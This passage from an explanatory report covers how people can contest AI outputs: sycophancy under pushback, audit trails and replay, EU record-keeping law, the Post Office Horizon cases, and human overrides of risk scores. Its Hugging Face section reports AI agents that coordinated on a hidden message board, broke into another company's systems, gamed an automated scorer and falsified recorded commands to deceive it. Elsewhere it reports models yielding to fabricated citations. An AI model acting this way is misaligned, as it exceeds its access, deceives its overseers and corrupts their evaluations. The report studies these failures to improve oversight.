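| Qwen3-4B, exam questions | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, exam questions | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
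| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, exam questions | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, science questions | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When the Qwen models had room to reason, they corrected far more of their wrong answers, and pushback improved their accuracy. Limiting their reasoning had less effect on how many right answers they abandoned. The changes for OLMo-2, a model from the research institute AI2, were too small to distinguish from chance.

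An important part of the gain may come from letting the models reason at all. They had to give their first answer without writing any steps, so the challenge was also their first chance to work the problem out. Lee did not include a group in which the user asked the model to think again without disagreeing. In ordinary use, models often reason before their first answer, so there may be less left for a challenge to correct.

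*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable pattern. On short factual questions, challenges without content broke right answers and did not repair wrong ones. Asking again did not repair wrong answers either. The type of question may explain the difference, because a model can find a calculation error by redoing the calculation but cannot correct a minor poet's birthplace that way. Models also differ considerably. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback without content changed the answers of three older models of similar size in 0.8%, 10.7% and 38.6% of the cases counted.

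A model's reply to an objection can suggest that it has changed its answer when it hasn't. OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its replies on exam questions with a concession such as "You're right", but it dropped only 19.7% of its right answers. A user who read only the first line would often think that the objection had succeeded. High confidence did not always stop a model from abandoning a right answer when challenged. Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

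### The same number of changed answers

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A user challenges every answer, and each model changes 20 of them.

| | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Answers changed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 86 |
| Model B | 70 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 54 |

Model A found its mistakes when challenged, while model B mostly gave in. A test that reported only the share of changed answers would give both models 20%. According to *FIGS* (2026), the SycEval benchmark has roughly this problem. It reports the two kinds of change separately but combines them in its overall sycophancy rate.

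Lee gives a formula for the effect of challenging every answer. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model drops, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*.

Pushback helps when *a*, the share of answers the model first gets right, is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the rate at which it corrects wrong answers and *k* is the rate at which it drops right ones. For OLMo-2 on the science questions, this break-even point is 74.2%, slightly below the 76.6% it got right, so its estimated change is negative. The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so for pushback to help, it must correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it drops right ones.

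But people don't challenge everything. If they challenge a share *w* of the wrong answers and a share *r* of the right ones, the formula becomes

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *w* × *c* − *a* × *r* × *k*,

assuming that the model is no more or less likely to give way on the answers that people pick. With short replies, Qwen3-8B lost 2.6 points when the user challenged every answer. It would break even with a user who challenged wrong answers about 1.4 times as often as right ones. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer rejected wrong answers 1.2 times as often as right ones, and people who saw the trace did so 1.8 times as often. The tasks and models were different, and rejecting an answer isn't the same as arguing with it. Still, the comparison illustrates how a modest improvement in people's discrimination could turn pushback from a harmful habit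 into a useful one.

### Disagreeing with an argument

To test whether a model's response depends on the merit of an argument, the user has to give reasons, some good and some bad, rather than just ask "Are you sure?", which contains no argument. *FIGS* describes how SycEval makes its challenges progressively stronger. The user first contradicts the answer, then claims expertise, then adds a justification, and finally adds a fabricated citation.

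*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a similar series. Another model invents convincing support for a wrong answer if the tested model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. The paper calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy.

The second kind can reasonably be called sycophancy even though the model ends up with the right answer, because the support it accepted was made up. A model that accepts a fictitious article in favour of the truth will probably accept one against it, so a confident user with a false belief could talk it out of a right answer. Correcting a wrong answer can therefore be as poor a sign of openness as dropping a right one. A better test would offer sound and unsound arguments for the same conclusion and check whether the model responds differently to them.

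*Not One Belief* suggests that when a user disputes a short factual answer, models respond almost entirely to the alternative answer the user states and hardly at all to the disagreement itself. If so, a user who merely says that a date looks wrong runs little risk of swaying the model, while one who asks "wasn't it 1912?" may get 1912 back whether or not it is true.

The trace may not reveal that this has happened. In Young's test, Claude found that traces acknowledged the professor's opinion in only 53.9% of the cases where that opinion had changed the answer. The same may be true of a user's opinion, though Young did not test one. If so, the user would see a new answer with a new argument for it and take the change as proof that the objection was sound.

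### Making models harder to push around

Making models firmer can protect their right answers but also stop them from correcting wrong ones. Lee made Qwen3-4B firmer with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in one direction. Strong steering reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same.

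Lee then applied the steering only when a separate predictor classified the first answer as right. This raised accuracy by at most one point because the predictor made too many mistakes. A plain instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

These trials mostly made the model answer without any reasoning. Lee has evidence that correcting wrong answers and dropping right ones are less closely linked when a model can reason at length. With short replies, a pattern in the model's internal state that predicted which wrong answers it would correct also helped to predict which right answers it would drop. With full replies, it no longer did. Letting a model reason at length may therefore be a better remedy than making it more resistant to objections. However, Lee tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may behave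 differently.

### Questioning the model's own argument

Pushback tests need questions with known answers. A moral dilemma or a disputed policy may not have one, and how convincing the model sounds is a poor substitute. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates between people and language models on a British political topic. Members of the public ranked the models as the most persuasive. Under a formal system that tracked which arguments survived the other side's attacks, the models rated substantially lower and people remained competitive.

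Henselmans and colleagues tried to measure directly whether a model can defend its reasoning. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer and tested each response in four phases.

1. The model gives a verdict, and the researchers separate the reasoning that came before it from the justification that the model presents to the reader.
2. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the type of argument in each text and asks the questions that usually test that type. An argument from consequences, for example, invites the question of how likely the consequences are.
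3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the defence. They ask whether its claims are reasonable, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether they give enough support for it. People settled the cases in which the two judges disagreed about a failure.

A defence failed if it got the lowest score on any criterion. GPT-5.4 failed 1% of the time and six other models failed between 3% and 13%, while Meta's Llama 3.3 failed 50.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8%. The models failed mainly because their claims did not support the conclusion well enough after the questioning. They almost never went off topic.

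The models' reasoning held up slightly better than the justifications they presented to readers, by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The set-up may explain part of this difference, because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only one. The reasoning and justifications differed more in the type of argument they used. The types didn't match in 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model, and arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications. Some of the mismatch could be noise, since a single judge assigned all the labels and a text can fit more than one label. If much of it is real, a person who contests the justification will often be attacking an argument that played little part in the verdict.

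The failure rates are harder to interpret. Low-scoring defences contained more words like "might" and more expressions of doubt, but only 2.1% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Typically the model kept its verdict but qualified its claims after being questioned. This can be evasion or an honest response to a question that exposes a real weakness, and the researchers acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish the two. Claude's high failure rate could therefore mean that it defends its views badly or that it takes objections more seriously than GPT-5.4 does.

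## Audit trails and what investigators can reconstruct from them

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, as it did in many of the hint tests, so someone who disputes the answer may need another kind of record. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of inputs, model versions, actions and approvals. The software around the model writes it as events happen, so it doesn't depend on the model's own account. Suppose a lender's model writes in its trace that it checked an applicant's credit record. If a complete audit trail contains no request to the credit bureau, the model didn't make that check.

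An audit trail can establish that Kenji's race was in the file the employer's model received, but not that it affected the rejection. It can also list the cases a legal research tool retrieved, but No5, a barristers' chambers, argues in an opinion piece that an answer can cite only real cases and still be based on a misreading of them.

### The records needed for one decision

Suppose a lender refuses a loan because its system recorded the applicant's income as 2,400 a month, when she earns 4,200. A program read the figure from her payslip, a language model recommended refusal, and a loan officer approved the recommendation. An investigator would need roughly these records to find out what went wrong.

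| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Times of all events | Did the officer decide before or after the applicant sent a correction? |
| Inputs as they arrived | What income was on the payslip? |
| Tool calls and their results | What figure did the payslip reader pass to the model? |
| Retrieved documents, with version numbers | Which lending policy did the system give the model? |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Was this the model that the lender had tested? |
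| Output, and what the officer's screen displayed | Did the officer see the income figure or only a score? |
| Approval, with the name, the time and the files opened | Did the officer look at the payslip? |
| Known faults and changes to the software | Had the payslip reader made this mistake before? |

If the payslip shows 4,200 and the document reader returned 2,400, the reader misread it. If the reader also returned 4,200, the model got the figure wrong. If the payslip itself shows 2,400, the applicant sent the wrong one or her employer made a mistake. The record of known faults matters beyond this case, because a faulty reader has probably misread other people's payslips too.

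### Tamper evidence

The lender keeps the log, and it is also a party to the dispute. One common protection against later changes is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. The fingerprint of each log entry covers both its own text and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*h*(*n*) = H(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1)).

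If the lender later alters entry 3, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 4. The lender could hide the change by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 3 onwards, unless it has regularly sent the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, who can compare it with the chain later.

A hash chain protects only entries already in the log. It can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, and it preserves false entries as securely as true ones. If the payslip reader wrote 2,400, the chain can prove that nobody changed the figure afterwards, but not that the figure was correct.

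### Replay

Investigators can also feed the logged inputs back into the model to see whether it gives the same output. A language model may give a different one, even if the log is accurate, because it normally chooses each word partly at random. Switching off the randomness helps but doesn't guarantee the same text. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the provider is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

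The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. A tool that looks something up may return a different result today, so the log has to include the original results.

A failed replay therefore doesn't prove that the log is false, but repeated replays can be informative. Suppose investigators run Kenji's application 100 times as he submitted it and 100 times with only his race changed, and the model rejects the original 80 times and the changed version 50 times. The difference is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With only ten runs of each version, a difference of 8 rejections to 5 could easily be chance. This test can show whether race mattered, which investigators can't learn from the log alone. But Kenji can't run it unless the employer or a court gives him the exact file, the instructions and access to the same model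 version.

### Record-keeping duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging in "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the companies that provide them to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

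These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm COBALT, postponed them. The new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

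The logging duties will help Kenji only indirectly. Article 12 mainly covers identifying risks and monitoring systems in use, and it sets minimum log contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems. A recruiter could probably comply without keeping everything in the table above. None of the three articles entitles Kenji to see the log, so any right to challenge the decision must come from elsewhere. Six months is also short for someone who discovers an error late. In Britain, courts are still hearing appeals over accounting software that the Post Office used before 1999.

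### The Post Office Horizon cases

Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches. From 1999, they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon recorded shortfalls, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmasters, and it prosecuted many of them. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

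The accused could see the shortfalls in their own accounts, and some argued that the computer was to blame. But the Post Office did not disclose what it and Fujitsu knew about Horizon's bugs, and the accused had no means of locating the error themselves. A member of the House of Lords writes in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that all they could do in court was point to the shortfalls.

This lack of access was decisive because courts in England and Wales have presumed since 2000 that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that before then, a prosecutor who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Post Office had argued for the change.

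To overcome the presumption, a defendant only has to show that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence that could have raised this doubt about Horizon.

In the civil case *Bates v Post Office*, the sub-postmasters' side gained access to Fujitsu's internal error records. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in 2021, and a law passed in 2024 overturned around 900 at roughly the same time, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office objection to Capture appeals is 'inexplicable and unconscionable'* recounts. The branch accounts that prosecutors had relied on had not changed, but judges could now read them alongside the records of known faults. A hash chain protecting only the accounts would have made the false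 figures look more trustworthy.

New Law Journal reports that the Ministry of Justice blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. This is reasonable, because abolishing the presumption would not by itself uncover an error log that one side is hiding. But the presumption also let the Post Office win without producing any evidence that Horizon worked. Under the old rule it would have needed some, though a court might have accepted a witness's general assurance that the system worked.

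In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a law to remove the presumption that computers work correctly and require courts to be satisfied that disputed computer evidence is reliable. She withdrew the proposal in favour of changes to court procedure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot noted that this left the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The committee also warned of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. Computer evidence is common even in driving cases, so this burden could be heavy.

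During the debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system. A duty to disclose known faults would be less of a burden than proving in every case that a computer worked. It would also have given the sub-postmasters the records they needed, if the Post Office had complied.

Sometimes there are few records left to disclose. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used Capture, a program that ran from floppy disks. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised the matter, and that campaigners and former users had to piece the details together. In May 2026, the Post Office was still contesting appeals against convictions based on Capture evidence.

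### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An agent is a model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. OpenAI then let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine records on its premises for a total of six days.

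METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew mainly on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and full reasoning traces, and on a copy of a message board. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

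From these records, investigators could establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also put the main events in order and see how the agents had divided up the work. They concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, not to steal the answers. This conclusion relies partly on the reasoning traces, which may not be faithful, but the messages support it, since many of those sent before the attack were about ways to fool the scorer.

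OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Most agents that stayed out of the attack would be missing from such a set, so it can't show what share of agents did so. At METR's third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, selected by searching for use of the message board. METR estimates in its final report that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

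Having two separate records also let the investigators look for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of it because many had small parts missing.

The agents had also falsified a recorded command or its result in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. They were trying to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Every falsification METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning traces, and at least one wrote in its trace that its false output had worked. In this case, the traces could help investigators find false entries in the record.

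Some questions stayed open for other reasons:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important. Fingerprints deposited elsewhere each day could have shown whether they did.
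- OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not replay its decisions.
- The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR had earlier called for independent investigators to trace such causes, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes it. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

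### Whether anyone has time to read the records

Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read all 1,300. METR therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Sol missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Its reports came to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only some of its work. They could not rule out that it had misled them, though they found no specific case of it lying.

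In everyday work, people have far less time for each decision than METR's investigators had. Some of the best evidence on routine checking comes from software companies, where colleagues review a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it goes live. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

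| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total amount of careful review increased, even though the percentage of pull requests that received it fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to those volumes, people commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

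AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. This suggests that reviewers were short of time and not especially trusting of AI code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects. The study covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

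Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that pull requests with signs of AI use were typically less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. That rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

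In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers say that the volume of AI-assisted work can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

An audit trail may not show how carefully someone reviewed a decision. If a reviewer approves without commenting, it might record only a name and a time, whether the review took half an hour or two seconds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) makes the related point that such records give limited access to reviewers' unstated criteria. The approval entry could even hurt the applicant with the misread payslip, because the lender could cite it as proof that a person had considered her case. A record of whether the officer opened the payslip would help her more.

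There is little controlled evidence that audit trails help people contest decisions. The Horizon and Hugging Face cases involved experts with unusual access, and the code-review studies did not measure whether users of AI agents read logs before approving actions. People in the experiment by Kim and colleagues usually didn't open links to sources, and an agent's log can take much longer to read than a web page. Researchers could test directly whether audit trails help by planting errors visible only in the log, then giving some users the full log, others a short list of unusual entries, and others neither. They could then count how many wrong actions each group approved and how many right ones it blocked.

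## Overrides and appeals in deployed systems

In experiments, researchers know which of an AI's answers are wrong because they choose the questions. In a child-protection office or a courtroom, nobody knows at the time whether overriding the system is a mistake, and often nobody finds out later. Researchers who study real overrides therefore need a substitute for the right answer, and their conclusions depend on which substitute they use.

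### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Starting in August 2016, software gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of items in the county's records. If the predicted risk of the county later removing a child from the home was high enough, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could then decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

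The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which made some of the scores shown to workers too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this error to test whether workers followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls and excluded those the county was legally required to investigate.

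| Calls | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Calls with a displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11–15 | about 30% |

Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, they investigated high-risk families about as often as calls with the mandatory label. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only at the top of the scale, where workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels. The discrimination ratio used by Bo and colleagues is therefore at least 1.16, which is modest.

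A recalculated score is still a prediction, so it can't establish that a particular family needed a visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also checked whether the county offered services after the investigation. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low and to 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgment, but there is no such result for the families that nobody visited.

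The workers may never have noticed the fault. They had heard the call and could open the original records. If, for example, the software counted no earlier reports about a family but the records listed four, a worker who read the records would have good reason to investigate, whether or not she realised that the score was wrong.

The software did not explain its scores or display the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have seen the false zero. But workers might also have trusted the displayed figures and stopped opening the records. These workers had experience making decisions without a score, and newer staff might have relied on the score more.

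### Judges who overrule a risk score

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

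The law directs these judges to release most defendants while keeping "misconduct" (missed court dates and new arrests) low. Researchers can measure misconduct, but a judge who releases more people will see more of it even if she picks them just as well as the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores.

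Some of those 80 will be people the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated this using the court's nearly random assignment of cases, which gives judges similar mixes of defendants. Suppose that 15% of those released commit misconduct under judges who release 90% of low-scoring defendants, and 16% do under judges who release 95%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all of them gives 17%. If 20% of the people our judge released commit misconduct, her choices were three percentage points worse than the algorithm's.

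In the real data, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. These results depend on extending the line correctly, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other ways of estimating the missing outcomes.

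The better and worse judges used the algorithm's inputs in similar ways. The difference seems to come from what the paper calls private information, meaning facts available to the judge that the algorithm did not use. The reports included a description of the charges, the defendant's address, and sometimes a warning from a pretrial officer.

To test this, the researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, so the other facts they considered probably improved their choices. The worse judges did worse than its predictions, which suggests the other facts misled them.

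The worse judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses and too little to aggravating factors noted by the pretrial officer. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls this kind of evidence suggestive because the study had only 62 judges.

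The judges had far more explanation than the hotline workers. Their reports listed the algorithm's inputs, and their training covered the scoring system, so they could have recalculated a score by hand. Most of them still made poor overrides. The two studies tested different things, so this difference in results doesn't mean that explanations backfire. When the displayed score was faulty, the hotline workers made decisions that fitted the corrected score, but this doesn't show that they could improve on a correct one. The judges were trying to improve on a score that worked as intended.

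### A randomised trial of discretion

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar child-welfare score in another American county, in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score for the risk that the agency would later place the child in foster care. They looked it up in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

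Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families. The improvement did not come from investigating more of the high-scoring children. Judging by their notes, the teams seem to have talked more about facts outside the score, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. For example, a high score may reflect old problems the agency has already dealt with, while a violent new partner can make a visit urgent for a family with a middling score.

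Hospital records are a better measure than the agency's own decisions because social workers don't write the records. But the trial compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't, so it can't directly show whether teams were right when they went against the score. It also had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, which would have been legally and practically infeasible, so Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done. They concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm alone.

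They suggest that the social workers benefited from having information that the algorithm lacked and from deciding as a group. The bail judges had much less information and usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. These differences could explain why discretion helped in one setting and hurt in the other, though no study has varied them while keeping the task the same.

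### Disagreements between doctors and AI

A biopsy or a later scan can show whether a doctor was right to disagree with an AI. But doctors usually order such tests only when somebody suspects a problem, so it is hard to check whether a doctor was right to dismiss a possible problem that the AI flagged.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of disagreement in Germany's breast-screening programme. Radiologists first read a mammogram without a warning from the AI. If they found nothing but the software had classified the images as highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted them to reconsider. The software also tagged some mammograms as normal.

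In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) had experts review cases at five NHS trusts in England in which an AI and the radiology report disagreed. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, one radiologist judged similar disagreements about more detailed scans.

| Disagreement | Cases | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
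| Radiologist accepted a mammogram alert | 1,077 | 204 cancers |
| Radiologist rejected a mammogram alert | 1,156 | Not yet known |
| Mammogram went to a group of radiologists although the AI had tagged it normal | 8,032 | 20 cancers |
| AI and report disagreed about a chest X-ray | 26,505 reviewed | 4,994 with a finding that needed action |
| AI and report disagreed about a chest CT scan | 546 | Reviewer disagreed with the report in two |

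Almost one in five accepted mammogram alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, so the radiologists were often right to change their minds. That rate may not hold for the rejected alerts, because the radiologists probably accepted the more convincing ones. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out how many rejections were mistakes.

The X-ray figures show an actionable finding in 18.8% of the reviewed disagreements. The paper's abstract gives 23.9%, apparently by treating another 1,756 unreviewed disagreements as actionable. An actionable finding doesn't always mean the AI was right, because the disagreements went in both directions.

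Of the 558 lung cancers in the X-ray study, 53 were in patients whose X-ray was abnormal according to the AI but normal according to the report. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray was abnormal according to both. But following every AI finding would have meant pursuing many false alarms. In the reviewed cases, the AI was wrong about 11,284 suspected opacities (cloudy areas on the lung) and right about 7,931.

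The CT result looks much better for the radiologists, but the reviewer was also a radiologist and may have missed the same things they did. A later diagnosis would be a stronger test than a second opinion.

Bad advice can also make clinicians reject good advice later. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a language model that advised clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya. The clinicians lost confidence after receiving advice that did not fit the case, and they ignored many recommendations that would have helped patients.

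### What EU law gives the decision subject

Patients, families and defendants cannot override the system themselves. In the bail court, the judge had usually decided before the defendant appeared by video from jail. Someone in that position needs a right to make another person reconsider the decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, for instance if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

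In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

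A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have changed the result, so it may not show that a refusal was wrong, as with the applicant who asked to borrow 1,344. It would help the applicant whose payslip the software misread only if it mentioned her income.

That applicant might have trouble using Article 22, because a loan officer approved the refusal and the lender could say the decision was not solely automated. An earlier ruling, in case C-634/21 (2023), limits this defence by treating the production of a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on the score. The applicant would still have to show how much the officer relied on the score, which she can hardly do without the lender's records.

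Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, it gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not a right to a new decision. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The recent postponement does not cover Article 86, but it does cover the rules that define high-risk systems, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

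For online content, the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a complete appeal procedure. A platform that removes a post must give reasons and say whether it used automated means. Most platforms must also give the user at least six months to complain for free, and they can't let software alone decide the complaint. They must publish the number of complaints and reversals. "Automated means" can refer to an AI classifier or to a match against a list of banned images, so a count of automated removals doesn't show how many involved AI.

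### What a reversal rate can hide

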